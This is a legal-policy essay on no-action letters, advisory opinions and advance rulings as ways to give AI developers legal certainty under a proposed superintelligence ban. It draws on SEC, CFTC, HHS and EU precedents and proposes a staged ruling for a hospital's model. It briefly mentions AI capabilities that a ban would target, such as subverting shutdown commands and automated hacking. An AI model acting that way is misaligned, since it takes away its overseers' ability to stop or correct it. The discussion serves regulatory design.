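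In the formal request, Curry (2019), TurnKey's lawyer James Prescott Curry described the plan in detail and argued that the tokens are not securities. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 decision in SEC v. W.J. Howey Co., a scheme is an investment contract, which is a kind of security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Curry conceded that buyers would pay money and that there might be a common enterprise, but argued that nobody could reasonably expect a profit, because TurnKey would always sell tokens for a dollar each and a token would always buy a dollar's worth of flying. He cited earlier letters in which the staff had accepted similar reasoning about prepaid college tuition, prepaid funerals and seat licenses for sports fans.

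The staff replied on April 3, 2019, one day after the date on the request, but the negotiation was already over by then. CoinDesk's *SEC's First Crypto 'No-Action' Letter Took 11 Months to Secure* (2019) reports that Curry sent the first draft in May 2018 and went through about ten versions and as many as 50 phone calls. He didn't know the outcome until the letter came out.

Perkins Coie's *SEC's FinHub Publishes Framework for Digital Assets* (2019) lists the facts on which the staff based their answer:

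- TurnKey would not use the buyers' money to build its platform, which would be fully working before the first sale.
- Customers could use the tokens for flights immediately.
- Nobody could transfer a token outside TurnKey's own system.
- Each token would cost one dollar.
- If TurnKey bought tokens back, it would pay less than a dollar.
- The marketing would emphasize what the tokens were for.

Perkins Coie observed that these limits removed most of the features that make a token different from a gift certificate. According to a critical article in the National Law Review, people can do more with credit card airline miles. The staff had told Curry that he had "good facts", which suggests that a letter is easiest to get when the answer is already fairly clear.

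The hospital could expect similar treatment. The staff might ask it to accept conditions that would each reassure them but make the coding agent less useful, such as keeping the agent off the internet, confining it to the tumor model and stopping each run after a fixed number of hours.

The SEC has to publish the request and the reply. A company can ask for up to 120 days of secrecy, and if the staff refuse to grant it, the company can withdraw the request within 30 days and get no answer, according to the eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*. The delay gives a company time to launch a product before its rivals read about it, but a security firm whose request described a new way to break into networks would need secrecy for longer. An AI agency would therefore need the power to publish its reasons and withhold the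 method.

Publication lets other people learn from a letter, and the SEC staff sometimes allow them to rely on it if their facts are substantially similar. Evaint's *Jet Token is raising 10 million for Ethereum based private jets marketplace* (2019) reports that Jet Token, a competitor of TurnKey, told the SEC it intended to comply fully with the guidance in TurnKey's letter. TurnKey may have gained less from the letter. Crowdfund Insider's *Jet Token Files Reg A+ Offering* later said that little had been heard of the company since.

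### Whom a letter binds

In a no-action letter, SEC staff state what they intend to recommend. The commissioners, who decide whether the SEC will sue, can disregard the letter but rarely do. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* cites a 2019 study by the law professor Nicholas Parrillo, who found that these letters give weak legal assurance but that companies can depend on them in practice.

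A no-action letter from the SEC's staff does not commit the Justice Department, which prosecutes securities crimes, and private investors can still sue. In 2014 the staff told Wal-Mart that they would not object if it left a New York church's shareholder proposal about the sale of certain guns off its ballot. The church sued anyway. Cal Corporate Law's *Should Judicial Deference To The SEC Be Strong, Weak or Non-Existent?* (2014) reports that a federal judge agreed to hear the claim. The judge ruled against Wal-Mart. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2015, but it relied on its own reading of the rule and described the letters as only the staff's informal views.

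Other judges have deferred more to the SEC's staff. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, found that courts had variously called the letters law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and prosecutorial decisions. Many accepted the staff's interpretation as definitive without analyzing the statute or rule themselves. Nagy argues that this automatic deference is unjustified because it treats the opinion of a few employees like a decision by the full Commission. Courts probably defer less now, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves.

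A judge's deference to the letter would help the hospital if a case went to trial, but its lawyer could not promise the board that a judge would defer. The hospital would need the letter most when a prosecutor had already decided that the agency's staff were wrong.

### The defense of reliance on official advice

At trial, the hospital could also argue that the government may not punish people for doing what its own officials told them was lawful. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). A state commission had questioned four people about subversive activities and led them to believe they could refuse to incriminate themselves. But an Ohio immunity law had taken that right away, and the state convicted them for not answering. The Court reversed all but one of the convictions, calling them "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State".

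In Cox v. Louisiana (1965), the Baton Rouge police chief had told a civil rights leader that demonstrators could stand across the street from a courthouse. The leader held the demonstration there, and Louisiana convicted him of demonstrating "near" a courthouse. The Court reversed this conviction as well, reasoning that because "near" is vague, people have to depend to some extent on the officials who apply the law on the spot. Developers might likewise have to depend on officials to tell them whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence.

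*United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) extended the defense to a company that had relied on published regulations. The company had discharged industrial waste into a river. An 1899 law prohibited this, but the Army Corps of Engineers had long read the law as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the law covered all pollutants, but it sent the case back so that the company could try to prove that the Corps had misled it.

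Lower courts have since worked out what an accused person must usually show:

- An official with authority over the matter said that the conduct was lawful.
- The official knew the relevant facts.
- The accused actually relied on the statement.
- The reliance was reasonable.

A state official's advice is generally no defense to a federal charge. A no-action letter is also a poor fit for the first requirement. In its reply to TurnKey, the staff relied on Curry's opinion that the tokens were not securities and gave no legal conclusion of its own, so a prosecutor could argue that the staff never told TurnKey its plan was lawful. The hospital might still succeed, since a letter like this would encourage most people to go ahead, but the result would depend on the judge.

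Outside criminal law, bad advice from an official is seldom an excuse. A retired Navy welder lost six months of his disability pension because government employees told him an outdated rule on how much he could earn. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief For The Petitioner* argued that such mistakes cannot stop the government from enforcing the law, and in 1990 the Supreme Court refused to order payment. A hospital that relied on a no-action letter might therefore avoid a conviction but still lose money.

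English law has no general defense of this kind, but a judge can halt a prosecution that abuses the court's process. In Postermobile v Brent (1997), a council told an advertising company that its temporary posters needed no consent, then prosecuted it for putting them up. The High Court held that the prosecution was an abuse. Under the British draft, the hospital would probably have to rely on that power, which judges use sparingly.

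### When an agency changes its mind

PredictIt is a website where people bet on political events. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, set it up to produce data for researchers. Such markets normally have to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading in the United States. In 2014 CFTC staff sent the university a no-action letter that required the site to stay small and nonprofit. No trader could invest more than $850 in a contract, and no contract could have more than 5,000 traders.

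In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. They wrote that the university had broken the letter's terms, without saying which ones, and that the site should close all its contracts by February 2023. Traders, academics and companies that worked with PredictIt sued.

The CFTC argued that withdrawing the letter took nothing away from PredictIt, which was free to carry on with or without it. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Duncan, 2023), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. The letter had been requested to get permission before spending a lot of money, and under the CFTC's own regulations the recipient "may rely" on it. The court therefore treated the letter as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines the term broadly to include any form of permission. An agency that withdraws a license normally has to warn the holder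 and give it a chance to comply. It also has to explain its decision, which the CFTC's staff had not done. They sent a fuller letter in March 2023, after the judges had heard the case, but the court held that reasons given after the withdrawal came too late.

The ruling was preliminary, and James Ho, who joined the majority, admitted that it conflicted with decisions of other appeals courts. James Graves dissented, arguing that a staff opinion does not determine anyone's rights. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* supports the dissent and argues that the choice of whom to prosecute belongs to the agency, so courts should not review these letters. The CFTC had also warned that agencies would write fewer letters if judges could review them. Duncan answered that agencies gain legitimacy by giving reasons, especially when people have relied on a letter for years.

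In July 2025 a trial court declared the withdrawal of PredictIt's letter invalid, and the CFTC amended the letter so that a group of American academics could take over the market, according to PredictIt (2025). FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market* reports that the amendment also removed the limit of 5,000 traders. But the litigation took nearly three years, and a hospital might abandon its tumor model long before a court helped it. An agency could also avoid much of the ruling's effect by acting more carefully. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* suggests that a new decision by the commissioners, with proper reasons, would probably have fared better in court.

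The case of Upstart, an online lender, is closer to the hospital's because it involved an AI model. Upstart used the model to assess borrowers partly by their education and work history, which might have discriminated unlawfully. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, which agreed to test the model and share the results. The bureau reported in 2019 that the model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one would have, at average interest rates 16 percent lower.

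The bureau renewed the letter in 2020. Two years later Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model. The bureau wanted time to study them, so Upstart asked it to end the letter rather than wait. A few months later the bureau closed its whole no-action letter program, saying that the program had not achieved its aims. It announced a narrower one in January 2025.

Upstart could give up its letter because it was fairly confident that its model was lawful, and a mistake would mainly have cost it money. The hospital would be in a harder position. Going ahead without a letter could lead to a criminal charge, but its agent changes the tumor model every night, so a letter tied to one version would be out of date by morning.

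An agency may also stop answering requests. American shareholders can ask a company to put their proposals to a vote. For decades, a company that wanted to leave a proposal out first asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop considering nearly all such requests, citing a lack of time and resources after a long government shutdown, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). A company could still get a letter by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, but the staff did not check this claim.

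In August 2026 the staff ended that option too, and they no longer answer any requests about shareholder proposals (SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026)). The SEC's chairman had said that none of the "dire predictions" about the first change had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. A month later the Commission also proposed to repeal the underlying rule.

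Companies could manage without new letters partly because they had decades of old ones to rely on. A new AI agency would have none, so failing to issue letters would do much more harm in its first few years. Letters that staff wrote without examining the facts would also be nearly useless to a hospital accused of a crime.

### Quick answers and public comment

The main advantage of letters is that an agency can answer one question without writing a general rule. TurnKey waited more than ten months for its letter, which is slow for a company that wants to start selling, but security researchers waited more than eight years for a workable US rule on intrusion software to take effect. An agency can also learn from letters which questions people keep asking. Around 1970, one SEC office used most of its letters to tell people who held unregistered stock whether they could resell it. In 1972 the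 SEC answered that question for everyone by adopting a safe harbor, Rule 144. An AI agency could likewise begin with letters and turn the common answers into safe harbors.

Critics object that staff can make law through letters without public comment. Peirce (2014), in *Regulating through the Back Door at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, complained that the CFTC had used staff letters and other informal methods to impose binding obligations, and that even its own commissioners had no part in some of these decisions. *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary* (2016) argues that SEC staff letters on shareholder proposals gradually became something like detailed rules, though they contained little reasoning and companies and shareholders could seldom appeal.

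Letters also favor people who can afford specialist lawyers. The SEC's trading division encourages applicants to research all the available authority and include the results in their requests (SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*). A university laboratory could hardly pay for ten drafts and 50 phone calls. *Suing the SEC* (2026) describes a more cynical theory, which predicts that the SEC's informal powers will favor whoever is best at seeking advantages from government. The largest AI companies would have the most to spend on seeking such advantages, and agency staff who talked to them every week might come to see the risks as the companies do.

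Publishing no-action letters gives small laboratories some help, but they can rely on a letter issued to a large company only if their circumstances are similar and the agency allows it. No-action letters from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, protect only the recipient.

People who object to a no-action letter may be unable to challenge it in court, and a ban on superintelligence would make this weakness more serious. *Clarke* lets people who depend on a letter challenge its withdrawal, but it left alone an earlier appeals court's refusal to review a complaint that the SEC's staff should never have issued a letter. If an AI agency's staff wrongly told a company that they would not object to a dangerous experiment, the company's neighbors might have no way to contest the letter before the experiment began. Requiring the head of the agency to approve any letter about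 a large training run would partly remedy this.

### What a letter is worth against a prison sentence

A letter can be valuable to a firm that fears only a fine. In the earlier example, a firm gave up a £4 million project because a 1 percent chance of a £500 million fine meant an expected fine of £5 million. If a letter reduced the chance to 0.1 percent, the expected fine would fall to £500,000 and the firm would go ahead. The director who approved the project would be harder to persuade, since even a 0.1 percent chance of 20 years or life in prison is frightening.

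The risk of prosecution may also outlast the staff's willingness to honor a letter. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring a charge, long enough for a new administration to take office and change the agency's policy. England has no time limit for serious offenses, so an engineer there who relied on a letter in 2027 could be charged in 2040 by a prosecutor who had never dealt with the staff who signed it.

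The letter would still help at trial. Under the American bill's recklessness standard, it would be evidence that the hospital had taken the risk seriously and had reason to think it was small. It would help less against the British accelerant offense, which a person commits by intentionally doing automated AI research, regardless of how risky they think it is.

A statute could make letters much more reliable. The US Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 protects an employer from liability and punishment if it underpaid its workers because it relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the federal wage office, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. Relying on an opinion from the office's ordinary staff does not give this protection. A ban on superintelligence could likewise name the official whose letters count and make good-faith reliance on one a complete defense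 to prosecution.

If the agency withdraws the letter, the hospital should keep its defense for runs it finished while the letter was in force. The agency would still need the power to stop a dangerous project at once. For less urgent cases, the statute could require the agency to give reasons and allow a few months to wind down, so that nobody would have to sue to establish these duties, as PredictIt's supporters did.

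Upstart's trouble suggests that a letter should also state how far a system may change before its owner has to ask again. The hospital's letter could let the agent adjust the tumor model as long as it used only medical scans and stayed below a fixed amount of compute.

The agency should have a deadline as well. For small projects, the law could treat silence after 60 days as consent. It should not do so for large training runs, because an overworked office might then approve a dangerous one without reviewing it. If the agency refused or never replied, a prosecutor should not be able to use the request as proof that the hospital knew its runs were risky, because otherwise a cautious lawyer might advise the board not to ask.

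## Advance rulings

An advance ruling comes from the agency itself, and a statute requires the agency to honor it, whereas the staff who write no-action letters can't commit their agency, let alone a prosecutor. American health-care law has offered advance rulings since the late 1990s, under a criminal ban about as broad as the precursor provisions in the superintelligence bills.

### Advisory opinions on kickbacks

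The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer or pay "any remuneration" to induce a person to buy something that a federal health program may pay for. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the government can also stop paying for a company's products. Congress was worried about bribes, but the statute covers almost anything of value, including a free ride to a clinic. Regulations provide safe harbors for common arrangements. In 1996 Congress added a way to ask the government about other arrangements, at least partly because the penalties were so severe, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Pfizer, Inc. v. HHS* (Sack, 2022).

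The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the answers, which it calls advisory opinions. HHS OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs* sets out the procedure. An applicant must describe an arrangement that already exists or that it plans in good faith, though it may make the plan conditional on a favorable answer. The office won't consider hypothetical cases or a competitor's business. The applicant's chief executive must certify that the description is true and complete, and lying is a crime. Simple requests cost between $5,000 and $8,000, and complex ones about $10,000 or more.

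The office has 60 days to issue an opinion once it accepts a request. Time spent waiting for more information, payment or an outside expert does not count toward that limit, according to the eCFR.

A favorable opinion protects the applicant from the office's sanctions as long as the applicant does what it described. Nobody else may rely on the opinion or use it as evidence in court. The office can end an opinion if the arrangement changes, works differently than the office expected, or becomes riskier because of new technology or changes in the industry. The office will not then penalize the applicant for what the applicant had already done in good faith, if the applicant had disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly.

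According to HHS OIG, these opinions bind only HHS and the applicant, although Sack writes that they bind "the government". The Justice Department, which prosecutes kickbacks, can therefore disagree. In practice, a company with a favorable opinion faces little risk, because prosecutors would have to show that it knew it was breaking the law even though HHS had told it the opposite. The hospital would have less protection under the British accelerant offense, which doesn't require that kind of knowledge. A ban on superintelligence should therefore state that a ruling binds prosecutors too.

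An unfavorable opinion means that the office saw too much risk to promise immunity. It doesn't prohibit the arrangement, and the office takes no position on the applicant's intent, which a prosecutor would have to prove. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review*, a law firm's survey of 2025, explains that to get a favorable opinion, an arrangement must be so safe that the parties' intent hardly matters. Some lawful arrangements will fail that test. An AI agency that followed the same policy would refuse many harmless projects because it couldn't confirm that they were harmless.

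The office issued 22 opinions in 2022, 15 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025, for an industry that makes up more than a sixth of the American economy. Most of the 2025 opinions were favorable. Safe harbors cover many arrangements, and lawyers study the published opinions even though their clients can't rely on them, so the small number doesn't prove that the system has failed. But the office lost its chief counsel and other experienced staff in 2025. A system that issues a dozen opinions a year can help with unusual cases but can't make up for a vague statute.

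### Pfizer's request

Pfizer sells tafamidis, a drug for a rare and often fatal heart condition, for $225,000 a year. Most of the patients are on Medicare, the federal health program for older people, and had to pay about $13,000 of this themselves. Pfizer proposed to cover most of that for middle-income patients, who would pay $35 a month. Medicare would pay the other $212,000.

On June 27, 2019, Pfizer asked the inspector general's office for an opinion. In December the office told Pfizer that the answer would be no, and that the company could still withdraw its request. Pfizer argued its case for several more months and then sued. The office published its refusal on September 18, 2020, almost 15 months after the request. It reasoned that the payments would induce patients to buy the drug and remove one of the few checks on its price, since patients who pay nothing don't care what a drug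 costs.

Pfizer argued that the statute punishes only corrupt payments and that the office's reading would criminalize helping a sick relative pay for treatment. Sack and two other judges disagreed. They reasoned that Congress had widened the ban from kickbacks, bribes and rebates to "any remuneration" in 1977, and that "willfully" requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful but doesn't require a corrupt motive. They thought a generous relative would very rarely have that knowledge.

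Pfizer also argued that Congress must have intended a narrower ban, because a procedure for finding out what a ban covers would be pointless if the ban covered almost everything. AI developers might make the same argument. The judges answered that the procedure was still useful for deciding which payments are meant to induce a purchase. Drafters therefore shouldn't expect courts to narrow a broad ban on precursors just because it comes with a ruling procedure.

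The appeals court ruled in July 2022, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, as Morrison Foerster (2023) reported. Pfizer waited more than three years to learn that it couldn't safely start. It did get full reasons and a judge's view of the law, which people who are refused a no-action letter usually don't get. But its dispute was about the meaning of a few words. If an AI agency refused a ruling because it thought a model might learn to hack, the dispute would be about technical evidence, on which judges tend to defer to the agency.

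The office ruled more favorably for another drug company in 2025. That company gave its drug free to patients who couldn't afford it, and nobody billed Medicare for it. Bass, Berry & Sims report that the office approved the program largely because it was unlikely to raise the government's costs. Companies that read both opinions can see roughly what the office will approve, and some can redesign their plans before they apply.

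### Why taxpayers rarely ask

American taxpayers can also get a binding answer, called a private letter ruling, before they act, but few do. In *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009), law professor Yehonatan Givati attributes this more to strategy than to the usual explanations, fees and delay. A request draws the tax agency's attention to a transaction it might never have examined. It also gives the agency a full description of the transaction, which an auditor would otherwise have to piece together from the taxpayer's records.

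A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a plan would save a company $1 million in tax, there is a 50 percent chance that it is unlawful, and the agency audits one such company in ten. If an audit finds the plan unlawful, the company owes the tax plus a 20 percent penalty. Going ahead without a ruling costs 0.5 × 0.1 × $1.2 million, or $60,000, on average. Asking costs 0.5 × $1 million, or $500,000, because the agency will certainly look at the plan and will reject it half the time. The chance that the plan is unlawful appears in both figures, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Before fees, asking is worthwhile only if

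a(1 + p) > 1

where a is the chance of an audit and p is the penalty as a share of the tax. With one audit in ten, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the tax.

A ban on superintelligence would have much heavier penalties. In the earlier example, a firm that would otherwise proceed would give up its £4 million project if the agency refused, but would risk a £500 million fine if it went ahead unlawfully. Asking for a ruling is therefore worthwhile if the government would catch more than 0.8 percent of violations. The threat of prison makes asking even more attractive, so the hospital's board would probably apply if the fee and delay were reasonable.

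By this calculation, a company that expected its project to earn more than £500 million would not ask for a ruling, even if it were sure to be caught. Optional rulings are therefore a good way to limit spillover but a poor way to enforce the ban, because they attract cautious people with modest projects and may miss the companies the ban is mainly aimed at.

People are also reluctant to request a ruling if investigators can learn of the request even after they withdraw it. The US tax agency, for example, may tell its auditors about withdrawn requests. An AI agency could separate its ruling office from its investigators and let the office share information with them only if an applicant lied or described something urgently dangerous. Health-care law protects people who don't ask, because prosecutors can't use the failure to request an opinion as evidence of intent. A ban on superintelligence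 needs the same rule, because otherwise optional rulings could gradually become compulsory.

### The notifications that swamped the European Commission

For 40 years, European competition law drew too many requests for advance rulings. The Treaty of Rome banned agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempted those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the European Commission could grant that exemption, and companies generally had to notify it of their agreements to get one. Notifying also protected them from fines for what they did while they waited. Companies therefore sent in thousands of ordinary distribution contracts, and by 1967 the Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases.

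The Commission could issue only a few formal decisions a year and closed most other cases with "comfort letters", in which officials said they saw no reason to act. The letters didn't bind national courts, so companies that had applied for a ruling got something like a no-action letter instead. The Commission made more progress with block exemptions, which are safe harbors for whole classes of agreement, such as exclusive dealing.

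In a 1999 white paper, the Commission admitted that notification had uncovered very little. In 35 years, only nine of its decisions had banned a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. Companies notified their harmless contracts and kept their cartels secret, much as Givati's analysis would predict. Since May 2004, Regulation 1/2003 has required companies to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exemption. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but it rarely does.

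Self-assessment was tolerable because companies had four decades of decisions and several block exemptions to guide them, and because EU competition law imposes fines on companies, not prison sentences. A new ban on AI precursors would have neither advantage, but its drafters can still learn from the order in which the Commission acted. If safe harbors cover routine work such as tumor models from the first day, the ruling office won't have to spend its first years reviewing it.

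### Religious groups and exporters

A ruling office can fail even when it receives very few requests. Some churches use ayahuasca, a tea that contains a Schedule I drug, as a sacrament. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act may entitle them to do so, and since 2009 they have been able to petition the DEA for an exemption. GAO reported in 2024 that about two dozen groups had petitioned since 2016 and that the DEA had granted none of the petitions by that January. The agency had not set a deadline for its decisions. Soul Quest, a church in Florida, waited from August 2017 to April 2021 before the DEA refused its petition.

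The DEA tells petitioners not to use the drug while they wait, and requires them to sign their petitions under penalty of perjury. A group that already holds ceremonies must therefore either suspend them for years or tell a law enforcement agency about a continuing crime. A church in Spokane, Washington, obtained an exemption through a petition in 2025. But the sincerity of a religion and the safety of a ceremony are hard to judge, and an agency whose main job is to suppress drugs has little to gain by granting exemptions. An agency created to prevent superintelligence might behave the same way, because it would be blamed for approving something dangerous, while few people would notice if its refusal kept a medical model from being built.

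Exporters get answers much faster. A company that doesn't know which export controls apply to its product can ask the Commerce Department's BIS to classify it. The regulations give BIS 14 days for a classification and 30 days for a broader advisory opinion, though applicants often wait longer. If the product may be a military item, the company asks the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, and it can request faster treatment after 45 days. A BIS classification doesn't determine whether the product falls under the State Department's rules, so a company that asks only BIS may still break the law.

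These questions are easier because the product usually exists and the answer depends mainly on its specifications, such as a chip's speed, which an official can look up. An AI agency could answer some questions almost as quickly, such as whether the operations used to train a commercial model count toward the hospital's total. It would need much more time to decide whether an unfinished model will acquire a precursor trait.

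### The charter and approvals in the American bill

The Sanders and Casar bill has a review procedure, but it consists of licenses. One is a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence for systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar add monitoring "at all stages of the lifecycle" and say the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

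A company that wants to build advanced AI can't opt out of the charter process, so it would have to wait if the department never answered. A company that asks for an optional ruling and hears nothing may still act on its own judgment. An unfavorable opinion from HHS doesn't change whether the applicant's conduct is lawful, but building a system after its charter has been refused is a crime.

Licenses are the better choice for the largest training runs, because the companies with the most to gain are the least likely to ask for a ruling voluntarily. But the charter does little for the hospital, because the bill only lets the new department approve large systems. The ban on precursor traits still covers small systems, and their owners have nobody to ask for a ruling.

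Approval would not necessarily make a large system legal either. A company could get its plan approved and then find that its model can automate AI research, which is one of the listed traits. Unless the statute makes approval a defense, the company would then possess a banned system that the government had allowed it to build.

### Ruling on a model that doesn't exist yet

HHS can bind itself in advance because a drug company knows the terms of its own program and can certify them. An AI developer can likewise certify its data, training compute and who will have access to the model, but not what the model will be able to do. Developers can predict a model's average error fairly well from smaller versions, but particular skills are harder to predict.

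Suppose the agency rules that a hospital's project is lawful "provided that the model can't break into computer networks". If the trained model turns out to have this ability, the ruling no longer applies, and the hospital loses its protection in the only case where it needed any. A ruling with that condition is therefore of very little use before training, however carefully the agency words it.

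The ruling should instead depend on things the hospital controls. It could declare training lawful within certain limits on data and compute, require the hospital to run certain tests at certain points, and require it to stop if a result crosses a stated threshold. If the model then proves dangerous, the hospital has to stop, but nobody can prosecute it for the training it has already done. HHS treats applicants much the same way when it withdraws an opinion.

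Supporters of a ban can correctly object that a promise not to prosecute protects people who have built something dangerous. If a system might become superintelligent, the promise would not address the danger, which may begin during training. Such a ruling is suitable only if the unexpected result would be a tool that someone could misuse but that the developer can lock away or delete. The agency would have to refuse projects large enough to produce something worse.

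### A ruling in three stages

For example, a hospital might want to adapt an existing general model to read scans and patient records and suggest treatments. The extra training would take 10^24 operations, or about two months on 480 rented H100 chips, and would cost about $1.7 million at $2.50 per chip per hour. The project would be too general for an exemption based on training data, so the hospital would ask for a ruling.

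| Stage | What the hospital submits | What the agency decides | What voids the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The base model, data sources, compute limit, security measures, tests and stopping rules | Whether the hospital may train up to the interim test | A false or missing fact; a different base model; data or compute beyond the limits |
| Interim test, after a fifth of the training | Test results for the base model and the partly trained model, with access for the agency's own testers | Whether the hospital may finish training | A hidden or altered result; continuing past the test without an answer |
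| Final test | Full results, a fixed copy of the model, a list of the tools it will use and a plan for later updates | Whether the hospital may use the model on patients, with which tools, and which updates it may make without asking again | New tools, such as the ability to run code; updates outside the plan |

At the planning stage, the agency mostly checks existing facts. The hospital could add results from a small trial model trained with a hundredth of the compute, which might reveal an obvious problem. The hospital's evidence resembles the safety case that Aguirre would require, but at this stage it has to show only that the next step is safe.

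The base model may already be able to write malicious code, and the hospital isn't responsible for that, so the interim test measures only the increase in this ability. Suppose the base model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and the ruling requires the hospital to stop if the new model solves more than two extra. If each result is independent, luck would produce such a rise about one time in three, even if training had changed nothing. With 2,000 tasks, luck would produce a rise of more than two percentage points only about 8 percent of the time. The agency has to choose the number of tasks as carefully as the pass mark, or it will stop many harmless projects at random.

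Delay matters most at this stage because the rented chips may sit idle. A month's wait would cost the hospital about $860,000, about half the cost of the training. The agency could take 60 days to review the plan but should have perhaps five working days to review the interim test. If it can't meet that deadline, it should approve a planned break in training so that the hospital can release the chips and rent them again later.

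The final stage has to cover later updates, as a no-action letter should. One way to do this is found in American medical device law, which since 2022 has explicitly let the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. The hospital's plan might let its coding agent retrain the medical model on new scans each month, with the hacking tests repeated after each update and a limit on total compute.

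If the model fails the final test, the hospital still has it on its servers, and the American bill makes it an offense to possess a precursor. The ruling should give the hospital a short period, perhaps 14 days, to report the result and either delete the model or hand it over. Without that period, an engineer who suspects a bad result would have a reason not to run the test.

A lie in the plan should cancel the protection from the beginning. If the plan was honest but something unexpected happens, or if someone discovers a new way to misuse such models, the protection should end only from the day the agency tells the hospital.

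### Testers, trade secrets and large companies

An agency might not find enough people who can test AI models, especially since AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Suppose 1,000 developers a year apply for rulings and each application takes five testers two weeks. That is 10,000 weeks of work, or about 220 full-time testers. If safe harbors covered nine-tenths of these projects, the agency would need only about 22. Fees could pay for more staff, and approved private firms could run routine tests, though the agency would have to choose the firms so that developers couldn't pick lenient ones. If the testers still fell behind, the agency could announce that it will accept fewer kinds of case, which would be kinder to applicants than letting every request wait for years.

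Developers will also worry about revealing secrets, since a plan for a new model may contain a training method that a competitor would pay a lot for. HHS warns applicants that freedom-of-information law may apply to what they submit, advises them to mark exactly which details are confidential, and removes the parties' names before it publishes an opinion. An AI agency could go further and test models on the developer's own computers, so that the model and training data never leave the building. It would still have to see the parts of a method that affect risk. A company that won't show those parts can go without a ruling, but it can't reasonably expect the government to promise immunity for work it hasn't seen.

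The third worry is that rulings, like no-action letters, favor large companies that can afford to apply often. The health-care rule that only the applicant may rely on an opinion makes this worse, because every small competitor with the same plan has to pay for its own. The rule makes sense because another company's facts may differ in some way that matters. An AI agency could publish the certified facts of a routine ruling, leaving out any secrets, and let another developer rely on the ruling after certifying that its own project matches those facts. Rivals would then be using a ruling that the first applicant paid for, so the agency should probably refund part of the fee.

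Lower fees and standard forms would also help small developers, but a company that helped design the tests would still have an advantage. The agency could ask universities and hospitals to help design the tests too. For the largest systems, some advantage for big companies is hard to avoid and may not matter much, because few small developers can afford 10^25 operations. The advantage matters more for projects like the hospital's, where a $10,000 fee and a two-month wait could determine whether anyone builds the model.

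## How exemptions are exploited, and rules against abuse

The easier it is to qualify for an exemption, a safe harbor or a ruling, the more a developer with a dangerous project gains by making it look like the hospital's. The developer may not even have to lie, since many well-known abuses in other fields happened in the open and were legal at first. They take five main forms:

- Designing to the line means building something that only just meets a limit, as Nvidia did with its A800 and H800 chips and hemp sellers did with heavy gummies. A developer could keep a training run slightly below a compute threshold and then improve the model in ways the threshold doesn't count.
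- Relabeling the purpose means giving prohibited work a permitted name. India called its first nuclear test peaceful, and an AI company could call its work on automated hacking safety research.
- Splitting means dividing one project into parts that each look exempt. The telecommunications company Liberty Global tried this with a tax plan. In AI, several narrow systems could together do what a ban forbids, or a developer could train a small model on a large one's outputs and present it as a separate project.
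- Changing a system after approval means getting protection for one thing and then doing another, as executives did when they canceled Rule 10b5-1 trading plans before good news. In AI this can happen by accident, because a model may gain unplanned abilities when its owner retrains it.
- Lobbying for a wide exemption means getting the loophole written into the law. In 2005 the US Congress exempted most hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas from federal rules on injecting fluids underground. Critics named the clause after Halliburton, a company that stood to gain from it. An AI company could press for an exemption for "research" that covered its largest training runs.

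An anti-abuse rule denies protection to conduct that meets the wording of an exemption or safe harbor but defeats its purpose. Staying just inside a limit isn't always abuse. If the hospital shortens its agent's unsupervised runs to fit a safe harbor, it has done what lawmakers wanted, because shorter runs are safer. The A800 was different because it kept all of the A100's processing power.

### Exemptions for peaceful purposes

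Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India had agreed in 1956 to use the water for atomic research and other peaceful purposes, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of India's nuclear test. In 1970 the United States warned India that it would not regard any nuclear explosive as peaceful, whatever its intended use. India read the agreement differently, and on May 18, 1974, it set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

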